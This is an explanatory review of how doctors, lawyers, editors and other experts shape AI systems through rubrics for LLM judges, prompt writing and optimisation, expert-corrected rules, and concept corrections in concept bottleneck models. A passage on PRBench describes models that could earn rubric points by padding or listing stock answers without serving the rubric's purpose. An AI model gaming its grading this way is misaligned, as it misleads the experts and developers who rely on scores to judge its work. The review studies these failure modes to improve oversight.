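Physicians' disagreement limits how accurate any judge can appear. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed in 28.0 per cent of cases where the conversation left out relevant facts or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4 per cent where the medical knowledge itself was uncertain and 13.2 per cent where nothing was uncertain. An expert who writes test questions can therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by stating the patient's age, medicines and history.

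Missing information, however, explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, and the choice of criterion explained between 4 and 7 per cent. Most of the variation depended on the particular combination of answer and criterion. For instance, one physician might accept "check with someone qualified" as a suggestion to ask a pharmacist, while another might not. Physicians agreed most on clearly good and clearly bad answers.

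Szymanski and colleagues suggest using LLM judges to eliminate the weakest of many models and having experts compare the rest. This saves expert time, but it is safe only if experts would also reject the models that the judges rank lowest. A team can test this by sending experts a few of the eliminated models' answers.

### Criteria that change during grading

Experts often can't write a complete rubric in advance. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps people set up automatic checks for a language model's outputs. EvalGen suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and writes several versions of a check for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the user marks sample outputs as good or bad. The tool then keeps the version of each check that best matches those marks.

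The researchers watched nine people use EvalGen on a system that picked out well-known people and organisations from Twitter posts. As the participants graded more outputs, they redefined some of their criteria and added others, and several went back to correct earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria partly by grading.

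Two participants graded outputs before choosing criteria, and both found this very useful. One discovered rules missing from the system's instructions. Another participant, who had started with criteria, said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

All nine participants had built software with language models, so the study provides no direct evidence about doctors or lawyers. It was also small, and each session lasted little more than an hour. But the explanation does not depend on technical skill. For example, a doctor may not think to penalise advice to skip warfarin until she has seen a chatbot give it.

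Criteria drift is also a problem for a fixed test set. The people who write its rubric can penalise the mistakes they have seen or can imagine, but a later model may make different ones. Developers who want to keep scores comparable from year to year have a reason not to change the rubric, even when experts would now write it differently.

An editor that rescores saved answers after every change would let experts see the effects as they revise criteria. Some EvalGen participants wanted its results table to update automatically whenever the system changed, and the teaching consultants in the 2026 workshops needed something similar. Changing a weight requires only arithmetic, because the judge has already recorded which criteria each answer meets. The doctor could move her penalty from −4 to −10 and immediately see the dangerous answer fall below the others. Rewording a criterion takes longer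 because the judge has to check every answer again, but 50 saved answers require only 50 new yes-or-no decisions per reworded criterion.

The editor should show both the bad outputs that the checks miss and the good ones they wrongly fail, because reducing one kind of mistake can increase the other. Shankar and colleagues tested EvalGen's checks on 84 summaries of calls between doctors and patients, 27 of which were bad, for example because they included personal information. The checks caught a third of the bad summaries and wrongly failed about 10 per cent of the good ones. On product descriptions, they caught 73 per cent of the bad outputs but wrongly failed 39 per cent of the good ones.

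An expert can also fit her rubric too closely to the answers she sees while revising it. To guard against this, a team could have her grade some other answers, keep them out of the editor, and compare her grades with the final rubric's scores for the same answers.

### How much control rubric authors have

Domain experts, rather than engineers, sometimes decide how much each criterion counts. In PRBench, the experts who wrote the criteria also chose their weights, and at Vanguard, experts set the weights of the four criteria. Vanguard's engineers decided how much the whole rubric counted relative to the automatic measure, but the results barely changed across the three settings they tried.

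Rubric authors have much less control after the rubric is written. In the Vanguard method, the experts finish their work before training begins, and none of the four steps brings them back to review the trained model. With eight rewrites for each training question, the judge would score more than 600,000 rewrites using a rubric based on about 100 graded examples. If the experts overlooked something, the model would learn from that omission hundreds of thousands of times. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that blind spots can spread this way and recommend rechecking the rubric whenever the documents, the field or the group of experts changes.

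Experts who write criteria for a public test set have even less control over how a system is trained or released. A tax lawyer who contributed to PRBench can see in the published results that GPT-5 scored 0.64 on criteria about corporate and international tax law, while Grok-4 scored 0.16. But she can't make any developer train on her criteria or delay releasing a model that fails them. Developers may not need her for the next rubric, since several systems from 2026, such as OpenRubrics and ARES, generate rubrics automatically.

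Models can also satisfy a rubric without serving its purpose. One PRBench question is how a bank can keep enough liquid assets during a market shock without a forced sale. An answer gets 10 points if it gives at least three numerical warning signs, such as a ratio nearing the regulatory minimum. The expert presumably wanted warning signs that would help this bank, but a model could get the points by listing the same three standard figures every time. Another criterion gives 10 points for naming all four steps on a list, even without explanation, and nothing for explaining only three of them well.

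Padding can also earn points, because a longer answer has more chances to mention something the judge gives credit for. PRBench's results are somewhat reassuring, since the models with the longest answers did not score highest. But those results come from testing models on the rubrics, and a model trained on the rubrics might behave differently.

An expert could close such gaps by adding criteria, for example that the warning signs must fit the figures in the question. But she can't anticipate every shortcut, and a judge that applies the same rubric won't reveal the ones she missed. After training, developers could show experts a sample of the highest-scoring answers, without the rubric or the scores, and ask whether they would send each one to a client or patient. If a doctor rejects an answer that scored 0.95, she and the developers can look for a missing criterion or a wrong weight before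 anyone uses the model.

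## Instructing a system in plain language

A doctor who finds that a chatbot advises patients to skip their warfarin can add a penalty to the rubric, but nothing changes until the developers next train a model or choose between versions. If she can edit the prompt, she can add "Never tell a patient to stop a prescribed medicine" and get a different answer a minute later, without writing any code. The instruction's other effects are harder for her to know. For example, it might keep the chatbot from telling someone with a severe allergic reaction to stop taking the drug that caused it.

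### Writing a prompt and testing it

Early evidence suggested that people without a background in AI are better at writing prompts than at testing them. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) studied such people as they designed prompts for a chatbot. According to a summary on the website Chuniversiteit, every participant got the chatbot to do at least some of what they wanted. But they fixed errors as they arose, without fully understanding the causes, and none used the part of the tool meant for systematic testing.

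Language models have improved greatly since 2023, and current ones probably handle clumsy wording that would have confused earlier ones. Experts still need to test their instructions, because Vishwarupe and colleagues found that the same sentence can work with one model and have no measurable effect on another. Products can also encourage haste. In *Position*, Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue that a single text box invites people to ask for everything at once, and that a subscription makes each further attempt feel free.

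Newer tools let experts test a prompt as they write it. *LLARS* (Steigerwald, Stieler and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source platform on which domain experts and developers write a prompt together and see each other's typing as it happens. Each block of the prompt has its own history, so a counsellor can restore an earlier wording of one instruction without undoing a colleague's changes to another. One click sends the prompt to a model with sample data and shows the reply.

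The platform can also run several prompts and models on many cases. Two prompts and two models, run on 50 email threads from a counselling service, produce 200 drafts. Evaluators receive the drafts in random order and can't see which prompt or model produced each one. They might sort the drafts into groups from best to worst, and the platform then shows how often each combination of prompt and model reached the top group. An LLM judge can rate the same drafts, and the platform calculates how closely its ratings match the evaluators'.

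One project tested how small a model could be and still write subject lines for online counselling well enough. Eleven models wrote 253 subject lines, and five professionals and a language model each rated all of them, for a total of 1,518 ratings.

Steigerwald and colleagues interviewed six domain experts and three developers in online counselling. The experts found the platform intuitive and said that testing prompts directly gave them a feel for how to phrase a task. Members of both groups said it finally let them work together instead of passing documents back and forth. These reports are encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and the interviews do not establish whether the prompts or the replies to clients improved.

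### How software rewrites a prompt

Developers often improve prompts by trial and error. *Making Prompts First-Class Citizens for Adaptive LLM Pipelines* (Çetintemel, Raghavan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that helps clinicians review patients' histories. A developer starts with "Summarize the patient's medication history and highlight any use of enoxaparin" (a blood thinner). Some summaries leave out the dose and others leave out the timing. The developer then adds a sentence asking for the dose and whether the patient received the drug in the last 48 hours, details a pharmacist could have asked for at the start.

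Automatic prompt optimisation hands this trial and error to software. A typical version works like this:

1. The team collects examples, such as 60 patient records, and sets 20 of them aside for a final test.
2. It chooses a metric, which could be the score from a rubric.
3. The software runs the current prompt on the other 40 records and scores the summaries.
4. A language model receives the prompt and some of the weak summaries, and proposes new wordings.
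5. The software runs each new wording on the same records, scores the results and keeps the best.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until the scores stop rising or the budget runs out.
7. The team checks the winning prompt on the 20 records that the software has not used.

DSPy is a framework that developers use to build language-model pipelines. Çetintemel and colleagues describe it as an attempt to replace handwritten prompts with automated optimisation, mostly before a system goes into use.

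In step 5, the software can drop a sentence that an expert wrote. Suppose a clinician has added "If the record gives no time for a dose, write 'time not recorded'" to the prompt, and only one of the 40 records lacks a time. The prompt with her sentence scores 0.80 on average, and the summary of that one record scores 1. A new version of the prompt omits her sentence. The model then invents a time for that record, so its summary scores 0, but the other 39 summaries each score 0.05 higher. The new average is (32 − 1 + 39 × 0.05) ÷ 40, or about 0.82, so the software keeps the new version.

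The clinician could prevent this by changing the examples or the metric. The table assumes that her own prompt always averages 0.80 and gets full marks on every record that doesn't include a time.

| Records without a time | Score for an invented time | Average with her sentence | Average without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 40 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.824 |
| 1 of 40 | −1 | 0.800 | 0.799 |
| 4 of 40 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.745 |

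The stricter penalty only just saves her sentence, while three more records of the right kind save it easily. A clinician can choose difficult records well because she knows which gaps are dangerous and doesn't need to know how the optimiser works.

She could also ask the developers to lock the sentence, so that the software can rewrite only the rest of the prompt. But the software could still add a conflicting instruction elsewhere, such as "Give a time for every dose", and the model might follow that one instead. She therefore also needs to approve changes, and to see which words and which summaries changed.

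Some prompts may change while the system is in use. Çetintemel and colleagues propose a design that stores each prompt with its version history and lets developers write rules for revising it. For example, when an LLM judge finds a medication summary incomplete, the system could try again with another prompt or model. In a less automatic mode, the developer describes a change in general terms and a language model writes the wording. The researchers suggest systems could return to manual control in ambiguous or high-risk cases.

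The design is for developers and gives clinicians no role. A hospital could require a pharmacist to approve every rule of this kind, but a rule that looks sensible can still produce wording she has never seen. She would also need to be able to look up which prompt version produced a particular patient's summary.

### Correcting rules that a model proposes

Experts can influence a prompt without writing it. In *What Should an LLM Know?*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) had a language model draft rules about a task and then asked experts to correct them. They chose this approach because recognising a good or bad rule takes less effort than recalling one, according to their plan for the study, *Beyond the Prompt* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026).

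Most of the tasks came from software engineering, such as configuring a database. A database has many settings, and testing one combination on a real system can take minutes or hours. The aim was to find a good combination after testing only 24, with recorded results standing in for live tests. The experts' part worked as follows:

1. The model reads background material on the task and proposes up to ten rules, each with a reason.
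2. The expert receives the rules by email and marks each one as valid, invalid, uncertain or in need of change. Only rules that she accepts or rewords are kept.
3. The model uses these rules to propose combinations of settings, and the researchers compare them with recorded results. Each later email asks the expert one question. If a combination that the model expected to do well did badly, the question is about the failure. If the records contain nothing similar enough, the question is whether the proposed combination is plausible.
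4. After 6 to 10 exchanges, the researchers freeze the rules, and the model uses them unchanged in 20 separate runs.

Each run starts with four combinations whose results the model receives. The model proposes four more, and an ordinary search algorithm chooses the remaining 16.

Ten volunteers joined and nine finished, covering eight tasks. They had between 2 and 30 years' experience. Most were software engineers or researchers, but a mechanical engineer worked on car data and a public-health biostatistician worked on life-expectancy data. First replies were up to 19 lines long, and later ones were one to three lines. The experts finished in 5 to 17 days.

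The experts accepted 47 of the 61 proposed rules, changed 8, rejected 1 and were unsure about 5. The rejected rule recommended keeping one database safeguard on to reduce the risk from turning another off. A software engineer saw no point in keeping the first on once the second was off.

For each task, Srinivasan and Menzies grouped methods whose results were too close to separate, and counted how often each method was in the best group:

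| Method | In the best group |
|---|---|
| Language model with expert-corrected rules | 7 of 8 tasks |
| EZR, a search algorithm with no language model or expert | 7 of 8 |
| Language model with a task description and four examples | 6 of 8 |
| Language model that writes rules and checks its proposals against them | 5 of 8 |
| Random choice | 3 of 8 |

EZR did as well as the experts' rules on this count, and it took 0.04 seconds. The experts' rules had a small advantage in the typical run, with a better median result than EZR and the basic language model on seven tasks and an equal one on the eighth.

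The study provides only weak evidence that the experts' corrections caused this advantage. The experts approved about three-quarters of the rules unchanged, and the researchers did not run the same procedure with the uncorrected rules. Preparing the questions required an estimated 216 look-ups of recorded results in addition to the 24 tests allowed per run, although only the rules carried over to the runs. In their plan, the researchers described the Gaussian process model, a statistical method, as the best available for tasks with many settings, but they left it out of the final comparison.

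The procedure could suit busy professionals in other fields, since it required only a few lines of input at a time. A credit officer could correct ten draft rules about small-business loans and then answer one question a day. But measuring the result of each proposed database configuration helps the software find failures worth asking about. A drafted contract has no measurable result, so a law firm would need another way to choose questions, such as looking for drafts on which two reviewers disagree. The firm would also need to revise the frozen rules when the law changed.

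### Finding rules by editing answers

Editors at a Nordic online encyclopedia had trouble stating their rules until they worked on real text. In *Editorial Alignment*, Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026) describe helping the encyclopedia design a chatbot that answers from its articles. In late 2025 they discussed a prototype with four senior editors. The editors had a sense of the right tone for young and non-academic readers, but the discussion did not produce rules that developers could build into the system.

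The researchers held a second workshop in spring 2026, again with four senior editors, three of whom had attended the first. This time each editor prepared by editing three of 20 answers the prototype had given to real users. Their comments were mostly about content and structure. One answer about a form of neurodivergence was accurate, but the editor thought it left out so much that it could reinforce prejudice. When another user asked about train departures, the chatbot described the history and geography of the stations before explaining that it was the wrong service to ask.

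The researchers then showed the group four answers deliberately generated in unsuitable styles. One imitated social media, with emojis, and another was written as if by one schoolchild to others. The editors had to justify every correction with a rule already on their list or add a new one. In objecting to these answers, they added rules that had not come up in either workshop, such as avoiding figurative language, not making assumptions about readers and not addressing them directly.

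The editors ended up with five values and twelve rules. One value was "Respect the reader's time and attention", and one rule was to open with a paragraph that summarises the answer. The developers used the list to change the chatbot's instructions and the permitted form of its output. The chatbot then produced impersonal entries that start with a summary instead of conversational replies.

Enni and colleagues do not report testing whether the new answers follow the twelve rules or whether readers prefer them. They acknowledge that the editors had influence but no power. Management owns the project and can override the editors' rules, and it puts at least as much weight on reaching younger and less educated readers as on trustworthiness. The researchers suggest making the editors co-owners of the project, requiring a formal editorial process before anyone overrides the rules, and having editors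 regularly review the chatbot's answers.

### Building up a request through questions

A nurse manager who wants a website for swapping shifts knows her wards but may not know what to tell a developer. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for people in her position. It starts from a short request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform", and divides the job into a tree of smaller topics. For each topic, the user chooses between options, ranks them, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". The system summarises what it has learned, adjusts the remaining topics and finally writes a document specifying what the website should do.

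The researchers tested the system on 37 websites. For each one, a language model wrote a requirements document based on a real site. Another language model then played a user who had this document in mind but could not explain it all at once. An LLM judge measured what share of the original requirements the final document met.

| Model that wrote the document | No questions | Ordinary conversation | Structured questions |
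|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The 54 per cent improvement that Zhou and colleagues emphasise is Gemini's gain over ordinary conversation. Compared with asking no questions, Gemini's gain was 19 per cent and Claude's was less than 4 per cent. With both models, ordinary conversation led to a worse document than no conversation, so merely having a chatbot ask for more detail can do harm.

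The only real user was one non-expert whom the researchers hired to work through ten cases. The documents came closer to the target requirements as this person answered more questions. But the researchers had again supplied those requirements, so the study has no results from anyone who wanted a website of their own.

The researchers also trained a smaller model to ask the questions, penalising it for each one that the simulated user answered with "don't care". This raised the share of requirements met only from 52.7 to 53.6 per cent in the setting used for training. Adding a reward for matching the intended requirements raised the share to 55.9 per cent. Penalising unwelcome questions could be risky in a hospital, because the nurse manager might not care how long the website stores staff records, but the hospital's lawyer would want the system to ask.

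Zhou and colleagues warn that an early misunderstanding can affect everything that follows, and that their method is not meant for safety-critical fields that need expert oversight. A hospital using it for an ordinary website could still have the manager and the lawyer answer different branches of the tree.

### Misreadings, conflicts and unfinished intentions

A model may break a rule that it can state. On 49 tasks, most of them from software engineering, Srinivasan and Menzies had a language model write its own rules before proposing settings. This version was in the best group on 36 tasks, the same number as when the model wrote no rules. When the model also had to check each proposal against its rules and revise it if necessary, it was in the best group on 44. The full procedure cost about half a US cent per run. Self-checking did less well on the eight tasks with experts, as the earlier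 table shows, because a few bad runs lowered its average on some of them.

A second check could help with an expert's instructions too, but it won't catch a misunderstanding that the model repeats. If a clinician asks for a summary of "recent" doses, meaning the last 48 hours, a model that interprets "recent" as the last month will write the wrong summary and then approve it. She can reduce the risk by specifying 48 hours and including examples of a correct and an incorrect summary. The system could also show her how it interpreted the instruction, as the encyclopedia's chatbot now does with readers' questions.

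Instructions can also conflict. The encyclopedia's editors wanted to save readers' time, but they agreed that the answer about neurodivergence had to be longer. Their workshop's procedure was to discuss each contradiction and, if the group couldn't agree, write down which rule took priority and when. A prompt that several people edit over months needs a similar procedure, because each new sentence may be reasonable on its own but conflict with others.

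Disagreement between experts doesn't always affect the outcome. Two experts in the configuration study reviewed the same draft rules for a project-planning task. One said the effect of changing requirements depended on the size of the change, while the other accepted the rule on this as it stood. Their final rules differed, but the median result was the same. However, the search algorithm chose 16 further combinations in every run, and these could make up for differences in the rules. When a chatbot answers a patient directly, there is no later step to make up for a bad instruction.

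Jo and colleagues raise the more basic objection that people often don't know what they want when they start. Most methods that ask clarifying questions assume the user has a fixed aim and has only left out some details. But people often form their aims while they work, and a finished-looking answer can cut that process short. Suppose a lawyer asks for a draft settlement offer before she has decided whether her client should settle. The draft includes a figure, and she and her client may start discussing it instead of whether to make an offer at all.

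Jo and colleagues want AI systems to identify what stage a user has reached and leave more of the decisions to her early on. Their paper argues for research and does not test this proposal, but they did try two existing methods on realistic writing, teaching and advice tasks. One often produced polished answers too early, and the other tended to produce generic and sometimes unnecessary questions.

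The website experiment can't settle the matter, because its simulated users had a complete set of requirements from the start. The encyclopedia workshops give the objection some support, since editors discovered several of their rules only when they saw answers that broke them. EvalGen's users also revised their criteria while grading. Developers could therefore show experts a varied set of outputs before asking for instructions, and invite them back once the system has handled real cases. They should also let people skip the questions, because a lawyer who has already agreed a figure with her client only needs the letter.

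## Correcting the concepts behind a prediction

Many models that grade X-rays take no written instructions, so a radiologist who notices a misread image can't instruct the model to reexamine it. She usually can't correct the misreading herself either, because the model's intermediate steps are long lists of numbers with no clinical meaning. Making such corrections requires a different design, called a concept bottleneck model, which computes the grade only from properties that radiologists already use, such as how narrow the joint space is.

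### How a correction reaches the prediction

The model has two parts. The first, *g*, turns the input image *x* into a list of concept values, ĉ = g(x). The second, *f*, turns that list into the prediction, ŷ = f(ĉ). Because *f* uses only this list, an expert can replace any value in it and run *f* again.

Suppose the second part grades arthritis of the knee with this formula, in which narrowing and bone spurs each have a score from 0 to 3:

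grade = 0.2 + 0.6 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs

The model scores narrowing as 1 and spurs as 2, which gives a grade of 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.6. The radiologist sees that the joint space is narrower than a score of 1 indicates and changes the narrowing score to 2. The grade becomes 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.2. If her clinic refers patients with a grade above 2 to a specialist, her correction means this patient is referred. She could have typed 2.2 over the final grade instead, but the record would then not show why she changed it.

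When a domain expert corrects a concept in a model that grades knee arthritis, she changes a value inside the model, not the knee itself. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of swelling, which may accompany severe arthritis without causing it. If the predicted grade falls when she sets swelling to zero, she learns how the model weighs swelling, but not whether reducing the swelling would treat the arthritis.

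The same design can work for text. Suppose a language model answers five fixed questions about each supplier contract, such as whether it renews automatically, and a rule sends the contract to a senior lawyer if two or more answers are yes. A junior lawyer who finds a wrong answer can correct it, and the system then reapplies the rule. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) treats such systems as concept bottleneck models in which the questions are the concepts.

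### Three ways of training the two parts

The training data must contain the concept values as well as the right answers. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts each, and 11,788 photographs of birds with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. They compared three ways of training:

- **Independent:** *g* learns to predict the concepts from the images. Separately, *f* learns to predict the answer from the true concept values.
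- **Sequential:** *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from *g*'s predictions, including its mistakes.
- **Joint:** both parts learn at once, and training minimises the error in the answer + λ × the error in the concepts.

The number λ sets how much the concepts matter during training. If λ is very small, training can improve the answer even when the value called "narrowing" no longer measures narrowing.

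The table shows how the models performed before anyone corrected a concept. The knee figures are root mean square errors, which measure the typical size of a mistake on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Training | Error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary model without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

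Using concepts cost nothing on the knees but made the bird models less accurate.

Koh and colleagues then replaced predicted concepts with the values in the dataset. Correcting two concepts per X-ray cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, because its second part was trained on the true values. In one joint model with a λ of only 0.01, corrections slightly raised the error, because its second part had learned to use concept values that no longer matched the radiologists' meaning.

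The improvement in knee grading is probably close to the best case, because the simulated radiologist always supplied the recorded value. Radiologists also use these concepts to assign the grade, so each correction gave the model part of the answer. Whether a borrower repays a loan doesn't depend on how a loan officer describes the application, so corrections to a credit model might help much less.

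### When a concept carries hidden information

Suppose a hospital uses its portable X-ray machine mostly for very sick patients. During joint training, the narrowing value might drift from 1.0 to 1.3 on images from that machine, because *f* can use the extra 0.3 to predict a higher grade. The grades become more accurate, but the radiologist sees a value that suggests slight narrowing. When she corrects it to 1.0, she also removes the extra information *f* was using, so the grade can get worse even though her correction was right.

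Researchers call this leakage. Skirzyński and colleagues test for it by giving a model its own concept predictions back, rounded to yes or no. Rounding doesn't change which concepts the model predicts, so accuracy should hardly change. In models whose concept labels came from software, accuracy fell about as much as it did after real corrections. One of these models was right 71.9 per cent of the time on a two-way choice, but only 53.6 per cent of the time, little better than chance, after the researchers replaced all its uncertain concepts with true values.

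A model can also bypass its concepts when the list of them is long. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* that if the list is long enough, the final layer can reproduce an ordinary model's answers even when the "concepts" are random combinations of image features. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest.

Developers can reduce leakage by training the two parts independently and passing on only yes or no for each concept, although *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir et al., 2026) notes that this lowers accuracy considerably. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi et al., 2026) instead limits how much information the concepts can hold by adding a penalty based on mutual information, which measures how much the concept values reveal about the image. The penalty is zero if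 the values reveal nothing, so training has to balance a low penalty against keeping concepts that predict the answer.

The limit raised the accuracy of a standard joint model from 70.8 to about 72.7 per cent on bird photographs. Accuracy rose from 79.7 to between 85 and 86 per cent on a set of everyday objects. Results on animal photographs were mixed, and several models became slightly less accurate. Galliamov and colleagues report that the limit also made corrections more reliable, but they did not test the limit on medical images.

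Less leakage also makes an expert's mistakes matter more. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) compared several designs and found that the designs that gained more from correct changes also lost more from incorrect ones.

### Experts who are sometimes wrong

Most studies of concept correction avoid this problem by assuming that the expert never makes mistakes. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), researchers replaced every wrong concept in a cancer-imaging model with the recorded value. Diagnosis improved by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules on the ranking measure used for the credit scorecards. But the simulated clinician knew in advance which concepts were wrong, and the researchers say that real radiologists still need to test the method.

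*TRACE* (2026) presents a model that assesses how a brain tumour is responding to treatment. It estimates tumour volumes, calculates how much they have changed and applies standard clinical criteria to the changes. For one patient whose disease was getting worse, the model underestimated the volume of active tumour and predicted a complete response. Replacing two of the estimated volumes with the recorded measurements reversed the prediction. A clinician could remeasure those volumes, but the example doesn't show whether she would have noticed the errors.

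Skirzyński and colleagues simulated a less reliable expert. They generated pictures of two types of cartoon robot, which differ in body parts such as the head and feet, and trained a model to predict the parts and then the type. The simulated expert was right about each body part 80 per cent of the time. They also had a language model look at the picture and correct the predicted parts.

| Who corrects the concepts | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All uncertain concepts |
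|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect expert | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Expert who is right 80% of the time | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

An ordinary model that predicted the type directly from the picture was right 88 per cent of the time. The imperfect expert did slightly better, but only when checking a single concept. Checking more concepts made the result worse, probably because the concept-based model already had most of the others right and the expert replaced its answers with ones that were wrong one time in five.

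Like the simulated expert, the language model was right about 80 per cent of the time overall, but it achieved only 11 per cent of the improvement that a perfect expert would have, compared with the simulated expert's 42 per cent. Its mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that the model being corrected most often needed help with. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers about knees, their gains swapped too. A hospital choosing someone to correct a model should therefore give much more weight to how well that person judges the concepts the model gets wrong than to their overall accuracy.

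An expert cannot correct a concept that is missing from the model's list. In another version of the test, the developers had listed only six of ten kinds of robot foot, so 40 per cent of the test robots had feet that the model could not describe. Even with every listed concept corrected, the model was right about only 77 per cent of those robots, compared with 92 per cent of the rest. A radiologist would face the same problem if she noticed a fracture and the model had no concept for fractures.

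### Choosing which concepts to check

Checking every concept is rarely practical, but small error rates add up. If a model predicts 27 concepts, each with 99 per cent accuracy and independent errors, the chance of at least one error in a case is 1 − 0.99²⁷, or about 24 per cent. At 97 per cent accuracy, the chance is about 56 per cent.

If a radiologist has time to check only one concept, the best choice depends on how often the model gets each concept wrong and on what a mistake would change. Suppose the knee model scores narrowing one point too low in 10 per cent of cases and spurs one point too low in 30 per cent. On average, checking narrowing would then change the grade by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and checking spurs would change it by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. But for the patient with a grade of 1.6, only checking narrowing could change the referral, because an extra point for narrowing gives 2.2,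 while an extra point for spurs gives exactly 2.0, which isn't above the clinic's limit.

Koh and colleagues used the same order of concepts for every X-ray. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, choose an order for each case. They copy the second part of the model into a small set of shallow decision trees made up of yes-or-no questions about the concepts. For each case, the software finds the branches whose effect varies most between the possible answers and suggests the concepts on those branches first.

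One restaurant review praised the food and service but complained about loud music. The model predicted five stars instead of four because it gave too much weight to "customer expectations", which the review never mentioned. The trees ranked that concept among the first to check, and correcting it produced the right rating. The other ways of choosing concepts did not find the mistake.

On the bird photographs, corrections in this order raised accuracy faster than those in random order or in an order based on a simple weighted sum. With the birds on unfamiliar backgrounds, the tree version needed seven suggestions to reach the accuracy that the weighted-sum version reached after 30. A busy doctor would save less work than this comparison implies, because one suggestion can cover up to three concepts. Before any corrections, the trees were about four percentage points less accurate than the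 original model. No domain experts took part, and three PhD students in statistics or computer science labelled the concepts in the text examples.

### Corrections by real people

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of skin images with twelve doctors, who were consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each doctor looked at ten images and decided whether each showed melanoma or a harmless growth called seborrhoeic keratosis. The model predicted 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and its diagnosis was right for seven of the ten images. The doctors could move a slider for each concept and see the model's diagnosis update.

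Seven of the doctors changed concept values, making 93 changes in total. The researchers classed 48 as attempts to correct a mistake and 45 as adjustments, many of which seemed to be a way of exploring how the model worked. Furby and colleagues report that after the changes, the concept values matched the recorded ones at least as well as before on both measures, and in most cases better. They don't report what share of the corrections were right.

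The diagnoses did not improve in the same way. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis, and its accuracy on the images where doctors intervened mostly stayed the same or fell. Doctors who made changes reached the right diagnosis 78.6 per cent of the time, compared with 78.0 per cent for those who made none. The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a real difference, and it had no group that worked without the model. But the results suggest that a doctor can be right about a concept without improving the diagnosis, because the model gives that concept little weight.

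Doctors had agreed with the model's original diagnosis on 65.6 per cent of the images where they changed a concept, compared with 81.8 per cent of the images where they made no changes. Furby and colleagues interpret this as a sign that making changes helps people avoid trusting the model too much. The doctors may instead have used the sliders when they already doubted the diagnosis.

In the largest test, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 705 lay people in two studies. One group sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". The other identified two species of sparrow from features such as a striped chest. Each participant judged ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them.

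| What participants received | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and its six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

Participants who could change the concepts were at most one percentage point more accurate than those who could only see them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues left these people out, accuracy on the sparrows rose to 86 per cent, which was significantly better than with the model's answer alone. People who chose to use the feature may simply have been more motivated, although leaving out the others made no such difference with the emails.

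Participants changed 33 per cent of the wrong sparrow concepts and 5 per cent of the right ones. With the emails, where it was less clear whether a concept was present, they changed 22 per cent of the wrong ones and 9 per cent of the right ones. Because most concepts are right to begin with, even a low rate of changing right ones can introduce more errors than people fix. If the model got one sparrow concept in ten wrong, people would correct 0.1 × 0.33 = 3.3 per cent of all concepts and make 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5 per cent wrong, so fewer than half of their changes would be improvements. If it got one in five wrong, about 62 per cent of their changes would be improvements. Some changes were probably experiments rather than corrections.

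There is less evidence from clinicians, but some of it is encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews studies with clinicians and identifies six that tested concept-based explanations. In one, seven participants used an interactive tool for prostate scans, with positive results for understanding, trust and scoring accuracy. In another prostate study, radiologists gave poor ratings to explanations that only highlighted parts of the image. The studies differed in more than the type of explanation, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

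### Choosing and labelling the concepts

Each extra concept requires another judgement on every training example. Labelling ten concepts on 36,369 X-rays takes more than 360,000 judgements. With concept labels, a team may need fewer images. In Koh and colleagues' study, a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the X-rays did as well as an ordinary model trained on all of them. Radiologists would still have to record 11 values per image instead of one, so they would make 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 times as many judgements. That can be worthwhile if new X-rays are hard to obtain and a doctor has to look at each one anyway.

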